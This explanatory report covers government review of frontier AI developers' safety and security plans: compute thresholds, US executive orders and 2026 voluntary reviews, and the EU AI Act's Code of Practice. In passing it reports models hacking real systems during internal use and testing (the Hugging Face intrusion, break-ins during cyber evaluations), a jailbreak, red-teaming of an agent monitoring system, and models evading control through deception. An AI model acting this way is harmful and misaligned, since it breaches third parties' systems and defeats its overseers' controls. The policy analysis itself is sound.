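# Government review of AI developers' safety and national-security plans above a scale threshold

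## What it means for a government to review an AI developer's plans

Government review of AI developers' plans requires a company that trains very large AI models to show a public authority, or an auditor following the authority's rules, how it will keep those models from causing serious harm. The duty normally applies only to companies above a scale threshold, which the law sets in computation, revenue or some other measure. Companies at or near the largest current scale are known as frontier developers. They submit a safety plan, which laws often call a frontier AI framework. The European Union and California already have such duties in force. People still disagree about whether a reviewer should also be able to reject a plan.

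### Plans, models and conduct

A reviewer can read the developer's plan, test the finished model, or inspect what the developer does from day to day. Only the plan can be reviewed before training starts, when it is still easier to change course. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that before a very large training run the developer should hand over evidence about the capabilities and risks it expects, details of its information security, and its testing schedule.

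Testing requires a model that already exists. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, can give a model tasks and record the results. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers keep changing their systems, so a result that was accurate at the time can mislead within weeks.

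Inspection checks whether the company does what its plan promises. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Someone who only read documents would probably have missed them. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessors still mostly look at the model and seldom see a company's internal processes or the systems it runs only for itself.

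Testing and inspection get closer to the facts than reviewing plans does, but the main reason to review plans is that the danger can begin well before there is a product to test. Developers use their newest models inside the company first, a practice called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists how this differs from public release. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The model may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs. And since there are no customers, no user complaints or press reports alert a regulator to problems.

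Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model was in wide internal use during the later stages of its development. In 2026, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* traced an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face mainly to a research model that OpenAI had kept for internal use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said some of their models hacked real systems during testing before release. A review that starts at release comes too late to address this internal use, these intrusions, or the theft of a model still in training.

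### What a safety plan contains

Under most plans, if tests show that a model can do something dangerous, the developer must have certain protections in place or stop. METR counted which elements the plans of twelve companies include, and the table gives the counts from its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Some of the companies have since revised their plans.

| Element | What the developer sets down | Plans that include it, of 12 |
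|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need new protections | 9 |
| Full elicitation | How testers will draw out everything the model can do, so as not to underestimate it | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often tests take place | 9 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of dangerous capabilities | 12 |
| Security of model weights | Protection of the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run | 11 |
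| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the company will stop building the model | 8 |
| Accountability | Who inside and outside the company oversees the plan | 12 |
| Updates | How the plan itself changes | 12 |

The row on halting development matters most to a government worried about training and internal use, and it is empty for a third of the companies (Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI). OpenAI's plan shows how such a rule can work. It requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the company's "High" level, and during development for one that reaches "Critical", whether or not OpenAI intends to release it. An internal group reviews and approves the descriptions of danger that those levels are based on.

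The wording of the thresholds is a weak point. Anthropic's version 2.2 set one threshold at a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's threshold was a model that gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". It isn't obvious which of the two a model would cross first, or how an outsider would find out. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that company thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, so a company can weaken its own and still claim to be as careful as its competitors, who then come under pressure to follow.

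Plans also change after publication. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developer's own account of the revision did not identify 64% of the material changes by a strict standard, or 30% by a lenient one. It missed 70% of the changes that weakened commitments and 52% of those that strengthened them. These figures need some caution because a language model did the first round of coding and no human coded independently of the author. But they suggest that a reviewer should ask for a marked-up copy showing every change, because the newest version alone doesn't show what the company has dropped.

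### The ladder of government powers

Two governments can receive the same document and have very different powers over what happens next. These powers can be ranked from weakest to strongest.

1. **Receive.** The developer must send in its plan, or at least give notice of a large training run. The government learns that the run exists and what the company says it will do about the risks.
2. **Publish.** The plan, or a version of it, becomes public. Researchers, journalists and competitors can then compare the company's promises with its behaviour.
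3. **Comment.** Officials or independent experts assess the plan and reply. In Belfield's proposal, the developer argues in a structured document that the run is acceptably safe (a "safety case", a method that offshore oil regulators also use) and assessors send back feedback. The company remains free to ignore it.
4. **Order changes.** An authority can demand more tests or stronger safeguards, and fine a company that refuses.
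5. **Refuse.** Training or release is illegal until the government says yes. This is licensing, or approval regulation.

The last step, licensing, is larger than the others because it shifts the burden of proof to the company. An authority that can only order changes has to find a fault in a plan before it can act, and the company can carry on in the meantime. Under licensing, the company has to wait until it has persuaded the authority.

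Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) give the fullest early discussion of these choices in *Frontier AI Regulation*, and they are more hesitant about licensing than the paper's reputation suggests. They think that self-regulation will probably fall short, and that requiring a licence to release a model may not be enough, because the model can be stolen or used internally before release. They are therefore interested in licences for development. But they would reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and they thought it could be too burdensome for the models of 2023. They also worry that a shortage of expert staff would make the regulator dependent on the industry, that power would concentrate in the few companies holding licences, and that officials would abuse their power to refuse them.

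### Public safety and national security

A public-safety review covers harm the model could do to people through misuse, accident or loss of control. A national-security review covers theft of the model, disloyal insiders, foreign access, and capabilities of military use. Both would cover a model that helps a novice make a pathogen, but they differ in how much a reviewer can say in public.

Publication helps public-safety review, because outside experts can point out what officials missed, but it can defeat the purpose of a security review. A full account of how a company guards its model weights, including the known gaps, would help anyone planning to steal them, and a detailed record of which weapons questions a model answers well is dangerous in itself. Reviewers also need to know what a particular foreign intelligence service can do in order to judge whether the company's defences would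 hold against it. Governments classify that information and share it only with people who hold security clearances.

RAND, a research institute, has defined five security levels for AI developers. According to Belfield, no company met the third level, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, as of September 2024. He expects that companies may need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to meet the fourth and fifth levels, which defend against states.

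The usual compromise is to publish part of the material and restrict access to the rest. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and sending the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. Anderljung and colleagues add that a regulator should collect only what it clearly needs and show it to a small number of staff under clear classification rules. The public must then trust that the hidden part supports the summary, though an outsider can partly check this. METR, for example, has read an unredacted safety document and said publicly whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

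### Who has to submit: the training-compute threshold

Every scheme of this kind has to say which companies it covers. The commonest answer is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For the language models that dominate the field, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

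Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and below the threshold of 10^26 that the United States set in Executive Order 14110 in 2023. Many models use only some of their parameters on each token, and N should count only the parameters used. If our model used a tenth of its parameters on each token, the result would be 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds, although the company could still advertise 400 billion parameters.

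One can also estimate the same total from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the output of an Nvidia A100 chip at full speed as about 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week. At that rate, the 400-billion-parameter run would take 16,000 chips about twelve weeks. It would take longer in practice because chips in a real cluster do not run at full speed.

One advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer knows N and D before it starts training, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. Heim and Koessler add that a third party, such as the company renting out the chips, could check the figure without learning trade secrets. Training cost also rises with compute. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* noted in 2023 that training one of the largest models already cost tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold excludes small developers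 without needing a special exemption. Finally, compute correlates with what a model can do, at least among models built by similar methods.

Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, so models trained below a fixed compute threshold become more dangerous over time, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the largest training runs are also growing about fourfold a year, by Heim and Koessler's figures. At that rate, the frontier moves from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about twenty months, and a threshold meant for a handful of models begins to cover many more. That is a reason to raise it.

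Heim and Koessler recommended leaving fine-tuning after the main training run out of the compute count, since it usually added only about 1% to the total. But they also cite estimates that improvements at this stage can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A 5-fold increase would make the 3.6 × 10^25 model perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26. The case for leaving this stage out has weakened since 2024 because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score) now matters more relative to the main run.

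Developers can also let a model in use spend more computation on each problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model trained below the threshold as capable as those above it, though the effect was limited at the time because many techniques stopped helping after a point. The paper suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing thresholds and found none that imposes a duty based on computation during use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the EU, the US and the UK has set up an independent technical means of checking the training figures that companies report.

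How much these objections matter depends on what happens when a developer crosses the threshold. Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter to help regulators decide where to look, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise rejects it as a basis for high-stakes decisions. Missing a dangerous model is serious whether the threshold triggers paperwork or a ban on training, but catching a harmless one matters little if the developer only has to fill in a form. A crude threshold is much harder to defend if it triggers a ban.

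Each alternative has a drawback. Capability is closest to what governments care about, and the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, wants CAISI to write a definition based on it. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it is trained, which is a serious defect if the aim is to review plans before training. A revenue threshold is easy to audit and exempts start-ups, but it would miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. A threshold based on annual research spending would cover that laboratory and would not depend on how the company divides computation between training and use, but accountants would have to decide what counts as AI research.

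Revenue and research spending both measure a company, so they fit the argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models. This seems right for plan review, since securing model weights and having the authority to stop a training run are matters for the company as a whole. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises lawmakers to provide for replacing whatever measure they choose, as well as for updating the threshold number.

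### Where the idea came from

Government review of plans above a scale threshold became a serious proposal in 2023, and one early statement came from OpenAI, a company that would be subject to it. In February of that year, its essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* called it important that "major world governments have insight about training runs above a certain scale". Insight is the weakest form of review. The same essay said that it might at some point be important to get independent review before starting to train future systems, but it didn't say that the reviewer should be a government.

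Stronger proposals followed within months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that his company supported pre-release risk assessments as part of licensing requirements, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, also called for a licensing regime; *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes both. In July 2023 Gillian Hadfield and co-authors proposed a national registry of large AI models. Anderljung and colleagues published a paper the same month that combined standards, reporting and possible licences in one scheme. They gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple trigger, but warned that algorithmic progress would make it less effective over time. That October the White House used the same number in Executive Order 14110.

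## The White House, from compulsory reports in 2023 to voluntary reviews in 2026

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the first US measure to require frontier developers to report their plans to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Federal review resumed in 2026 and was voluntary, at least formally.

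### Compulsory reports, 2023 to 2025

An executive order instructs federal agencies and normally can't create duties for private companies. To do so, Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information about what companies can produce. The order told the Commerce Department to use the act to demand information from AI developers.

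The White House's order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) required companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" to report their current and planned training and how they protected it. They also had to report who held the model weights and how they guarded them, what safety measures they had taken, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. Until the government wrote guidance on testing, those results had to cover the model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, and copy or spread itself. The reports therefore combined parts of a safety plan with parts of a national-security plan.

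The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against misuse still met the definition, which is sensible because a thief or a careless update can remove the safeguards.

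Nobody can apply a definition like that before training, so the order also set computing thresholds. Until Commerce wrote its own conditions, reporting applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations by the company's figure, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

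Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to roughly 320,000 of the A100 chips described earlier, along with its location. At full speed, such a cluster would finish a 10^26-operation run in a little under twelve days, so the government could learn who was capable of a large run before anyone started one. A separate provision required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

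In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. Each quarter, a company would have to notify the bureau if it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, but never finalized it.

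The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Act to compel reports from the developers of the most powerful systems, and the bureau ran a pilot survey before it proposed its rule. Little else is public. The Act protects companies' answers as confidential, and the government has not published a list of the companies that answered or a summary of what they said. Nobody outside government can tell whether the reports changed a company's behaviour. The general threshold may also have covered few existing models. Outside estimates put the best-known models of 2024 below 10^26, so much of any reporting would have concerned future training.

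Even with perfect reports, the government would have had only the lowest level of authority described earlier, able to receive a plan but not to change or reject it.

After the revocation ended compulsory reporting, the government was left with agreements between companies and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that houses CAISI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. These agreements did not cover other frontier developers and had no provision for telling the public about the tests.

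### Mythos and the order that failed in May

The administration's view changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) traces the government's initial fears to this model. Anthropic chose to withhold it, and no official could have used a review to force the company to do so. A developer with fewer scruples, or a weaker lead over its competitors, could have sold a similar model.

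In May, CAISI signed further testing agreements with developers, and news reports described White House plans to vet frontier models before public release. Scaling Laws' *Rapid Response* (2026), a podcast episode from 8 May, discussed how such vetting compares with that of the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a drug before anyone can sell it. The guest was Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and co-author of the proposal for entity-based regulation discussed earlier. The episode also covered the executive branch's lack of clear legal authority to vet models. Congress has passed no statute that lets an agency approve or refuse an AI model (a later section covers bills that would), so a president who wants review has to persuade the companies or use a power from some other law, and the Trump administration eventually did both.

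The White House tried persuasion first, and it went badly. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, reports that the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office on Wednesday 20 May. The president planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the following afternoon. A few last-minute phone calls stopped the signing, even though the order disclaimed any mandatory authority.

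Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. It provided for 30 days of government access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. The delay therefore changed little, unless the number of days was one of the differences from that draft. That would be a large change for companies, which would otherwise have had to hold back a model for two more months.

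### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The new order is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns defending government networks. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review of frontier models.

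The agencies must first develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the White House's cyber and science advisers. The agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate".

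Developers could tell in advance whether they would cross the 2023 threshold, but they can't predict the result of a secret test. The NSA has good reasons for secrecy. Developers could train for a published test of hacking ability, and the test might reveal the agency's own methods.

The second step is a voluntary framework, which the agencies were to design with developers. It has to let a developer do three things:

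1. Ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

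Under the text, the 30 days run back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come before its public release, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 September and to the public in October, the government's access could begin on 2 August. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that handed a model over for two days would still be within the terms.

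The third step is a limit in subsection (c), under which nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement to develop or release a model. This only prevents section 3 from being read as a source of licensing power. It does not affect other laws, and section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have by statute, including under the export-control law that Commerce used ten days later.

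The order drops most of what made the 2023 reports a review of plans. A participating company hands over a model but doesn't have to explain how it protects the weights, what it will train next or when it would stop. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model isn't covered on the grounds that it could help someone make a pathogen or could escape its developer's control. Section 3 has no provision for a bad result, so if the NSA finds a model alarming, the order provides no next step except discussion.

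The Congressional Research Service describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety towards the security of AI systems and the networks they might attack. It says a voluntary process can fail if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the access period is too short to find the problem. The order came with no new money. The Service also warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems would give hackers one more place to look for them.

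### Two weeks in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos line, on Tuesday 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, but the model was offline by Friday. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security had sent the company a private "is-informed" letter restricting foreign access. The apparent triggers were concern about a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and a phone call from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon.

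With an is-informed letter, the bureau tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau doesn't have to publish a rule first or apply the same condition to the company's competitors. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes the directive as aimed at preventing use by foreign nationals. Anthropic took down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign. The export restriction therefore also cut off users in the United States for a while.

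Commerce lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later. Access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

This is the clearest case of the US government stopping a frontier model, and it happened outside the review that the president had just ordered, whose framework didn't exist yet. An export-control law is also an odd way to restrict a model, because it covers foreign users, including those in allied countries, but not an American who uses the same jailbreak. Material from Schneider's episode includes the complaint that Canadians had lost access to the models while loopholes still let the chips used to make them go to China.

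### A framework that few people have read

By late July the voluntary framework was close to finished, but *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) lists basic questions that were still open: the review process, the meaning of "frontier model" and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. In the first week of August, officials arranged to show a draft to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta at a meeting with the Office of the National Cyber Director. SiliconANGLE, citing The Information, wrote that the framework might also determine which businesses would get early access to models.

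The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. On 7 August, Tucker (2026) noted in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details were confidential even though the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI. More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

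The secrecy is hard to justify on security grounds alone. The benchmarks may need to stay classified, but a framework also contains administrative rules that companies must know in order to comply, such as whom to contact, how long each stage lasts and what happens if the company and the government disagree. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the document published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers can't recall model weights once anyone can download them, so they arguably have the most need to know the rules before release.

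### The September commitment

The case for looking beyond pre-release tests grew while the framework stayed secret. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that some of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had a real connection by mistake. The Hugging Face intrusion had also come from a model that its developer was running itself. Several company leaders, most prominently Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, were also calling for slower development.

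On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) names the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others use. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft, whose leaders were invited to the failed ceremony in May, is on the list.

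Each company promised four layers of control.

| Layer | What the company promised |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models hacking systems on their own |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems |
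| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and the auditors |

This is much broader in scope than the June order. It begins during training, includes biological and chemical risks, and covers the company's conduct as well as the finished model. An auditor who actually checks internal monitoring would see the part of the business that, as Brundage and colleagues observed, outside assessors seldom see.

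But the government no longer has a role in the review. None of the four layers includes an official, and the auditor works with the company and reports to a committee of its board. The auditor checks only whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do, so a weak control would pass if it worked as designed.

Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (AP, *AI companies will ‘self-police,’ Trump says*, 2026) and called the agreement with AI developers "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism for enforcing it.

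Opinions differed on whether that mattered. Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards a self-regulatory standard but listed questions it left open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center called instead for legal liability and regulation, arguing that competition drives companies to make unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public. His argument has some support from 2023, when the White House also collected voluntary commitments, from 15 AI companies, with no mechanism to check whether they were kept.

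### The Super Intelligence Force and its dates

The September text had no deadlines. A new task force, which Trump announced on 4 October and named the Super Intelligence Force, was given the job of setting them. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition regulator, would lead it. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. The force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

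On 3 December the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and agreed the first deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment on boards is weaker. Companies "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

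Because the pledges have dates, anyone will be able to ask in January whether OpenAI or Meta has an auditor, but it is much less clear what the auditor will do. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Awkwardly, the companies are also to hire auditors a month before the standards have to exist. The White House's statement leaves unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means one minimum for all six companies or a separate one written by each. If each company writes its own, the public would learn little from a clean audit about how that company compares with the others.

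### Does voluntary review work as approval?

Some people suspect that the reviews are voluntary in name only and that no large company would now release a model against the government's wishes. The first evidence to examine is the releases that changed.

Three models are candidates. Anthropic withheld Mythos in April, but by its own choice and before the new review existed. Fable 5 is a documented case of government action, but Commerce acted after release and under export-control law. The third is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. SiliconANGLE wrote in early August that the White House had recently "told OpenAI to stagger the release" of that model. This single sentence, in a story about something else, doesn't explain what the staggering involved, how long it lasted or what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. It is too brief to be strong evidence alone, but if it is accurate, it is the best evidence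 for the approval theory, because officials changed a release beforehand with no visible legal order.

None of these is a known case of the August framework itself delaying a model. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no delay has happened, because the process is secret. A company that postponed a launch by three weeks after a private conversation with the NSA would have little reason to announce it.

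The approval theory is legally wrong, because a company can decline to take part in a review and can release its model while officials are still testing it. Export controls give the government only partial power to stop a release, since they concern foreign access, and a company that can restrict a model to verified Americans might escape them. But that company would lose every foreign customer for the model, so the threat of export controls is serious for any company that sells worldwide.

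The Fable episode must have given companies a stronger reason to accept voluntary review. Before June, a company that skipped review risked some bad feeling in Washington, but the episode showed that Commerce could take its best product off the market by private letter within days of launch. Handing the model over beforehand seems a small burden by comparison. The Congressional Research Service makes this point more cautiously, suggesting that Congress consider the suspension's effect on industry compliance.

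The 2026 arrangement is probably best described as a voluntary review backed by a possible veto. Officials still have to act first, and the arrangement lacks the published standard, decision deadline, written reasons and route of appeal that a licensing system normally has. A company usually has more freedom than a licence applicant, but much less protection if officials intervene.

The link between Fable 5 and other companies' behaviour is inferred from incentives, and no company has said publicly that it submitted a model out of fear. A second example of officials using a legal threat, or good evidence about GPT-5.6, would strengthen the inference. It would be weaker if a major developer released a covered model without review and faced no consequences.

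### Speed and expertise against secrecy and favour

The informal approach has been fast. After Biden's order, Commerce took more than ten months to propose a reporting rule and had not finished it when the order was revoked, almost fifteen months after the signing. In 2026 the government went from an order to a finished framework in under three months, and it got Fable 5 offline in about three days. Because models now improve so quickly, a rule that takes two years to finish may come after the models it was written for are out of use.

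The NSA's part in the review is also an advantage. A civilian regulator could test whether a model finds software flaws, but it would have trouble judging whether those flaws matter to a foreign intelligence service or would let attackers into a network the government depends on. A standing channel between the companies and intelligence officials is useful outside formal review too. At the December meeting, the task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders can't verify that, but a quick, informed answer to such a question is valuable.

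However, the lack of penalties probably matters most for the September commitment. The government can threaten, and has threatened, to pull a dangerous model. It has no comparable threat against a company that hires a friendly auditor, writes weak standards or has a board committee that meets only once. These failures happen slowly and out of sight, and they are the ones a review of plans should catch. The competitive pressure on safety plans described earlier could also weaken the commitment.

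Political use is harder to assess. There is decent evidence that personal access affects decisions. Phone calls stopped the order in May, and a call from the head of Amazon apparently helped set off the action against Fable 5. The officials in charge serve the president and help choose which companies get commercially valuable early access to new models. None of this proves that anyone has rewarded a friend or punished an enemy. The jailbreak may have been a serious danger, and Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks. But an outsider can't tell from the June letter whether the action was a sound security decision or a favour to a competitor.

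Anderljung and colleagues worried in 2023 that officials would abuse a power to refuse licences. The events of 2026 suggest that leaving out the licence doesn't remove the danger, since officials found another way to refuse. The government could partly remedy this with little effort. The White House could publish the framework without the classified tests, and Commerce could release a short statement of reasons after each letter, once any vulnerability was fixed. Neither step would have kept Fable 5 online longer, but both would help competitors and the public judge whether the government applies the same rules to everyone.

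## The European Union's review of safety and security frameworks

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to manage the risks of their largest models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine developers that don't comply. The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so it covers American and Chinese developers as well as Mistral in France.

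### Which models the Act covers

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose capabilities match the most advanced of the day and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is in this category. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines count the compute used for later training and for generating synthetic training data as well as for the main run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving work from the main run to those other stages.

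A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The guidelines expect developers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins, so the notice can arrive months before there is a model to test.

When it gives notice, the developer can contest the label by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it. A developer might argue this if a training run went wrong and produced a weak model. The developer has to supply the evidence, and the label stays if the Commission isn't persuaded. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its test results and its number of business users. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

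The EU's threshold is more flexible than the one in Biden's order, because officials can correct a mistake in either direction. But 10^25 floating-point operations is now a low threshold, and the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. The Commission can change the threshold.

### From notification to release

Article 55 of the Act gives developers of these models four extra duties: to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns those duties into a procedure. The chapter is voluntary, and companies that sign it promise to follow it.

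Suppose a signatory learns on 1 March 2027 that a planned model will cross the threshold, and releases the model on 1 September. The table gives the latest date for each step under the Act and the Code.

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | The company notifies the Commission |
| 12 April | The company confirms its safety and security framework |
| 19 April | The AI Office has access to the unredacted framework |
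| 1 September | The company finishes its full risk assessment, gives the AI Office a model report and releases the model |
| 22 September | The full model report arrives, if the AI Office has accepted a delay and the company sent a shorter interim report |
| 1 March 2028 | The company updates the model report, if this is still one of its most capable models |
| 1 September 2028 | The company reassesses its framework |

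The framework, which is the company's safety plan, must define measurable tiers of capability for each major risk, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached, and describe the protections each tier would require. It must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, which gives officials some warning.

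The company must name the attackers its security is intended to keep out. They must include insiders and a group equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, which is close to RAND's third security level. The company must defend against a foreign intelligence service only if it expects such an attack.

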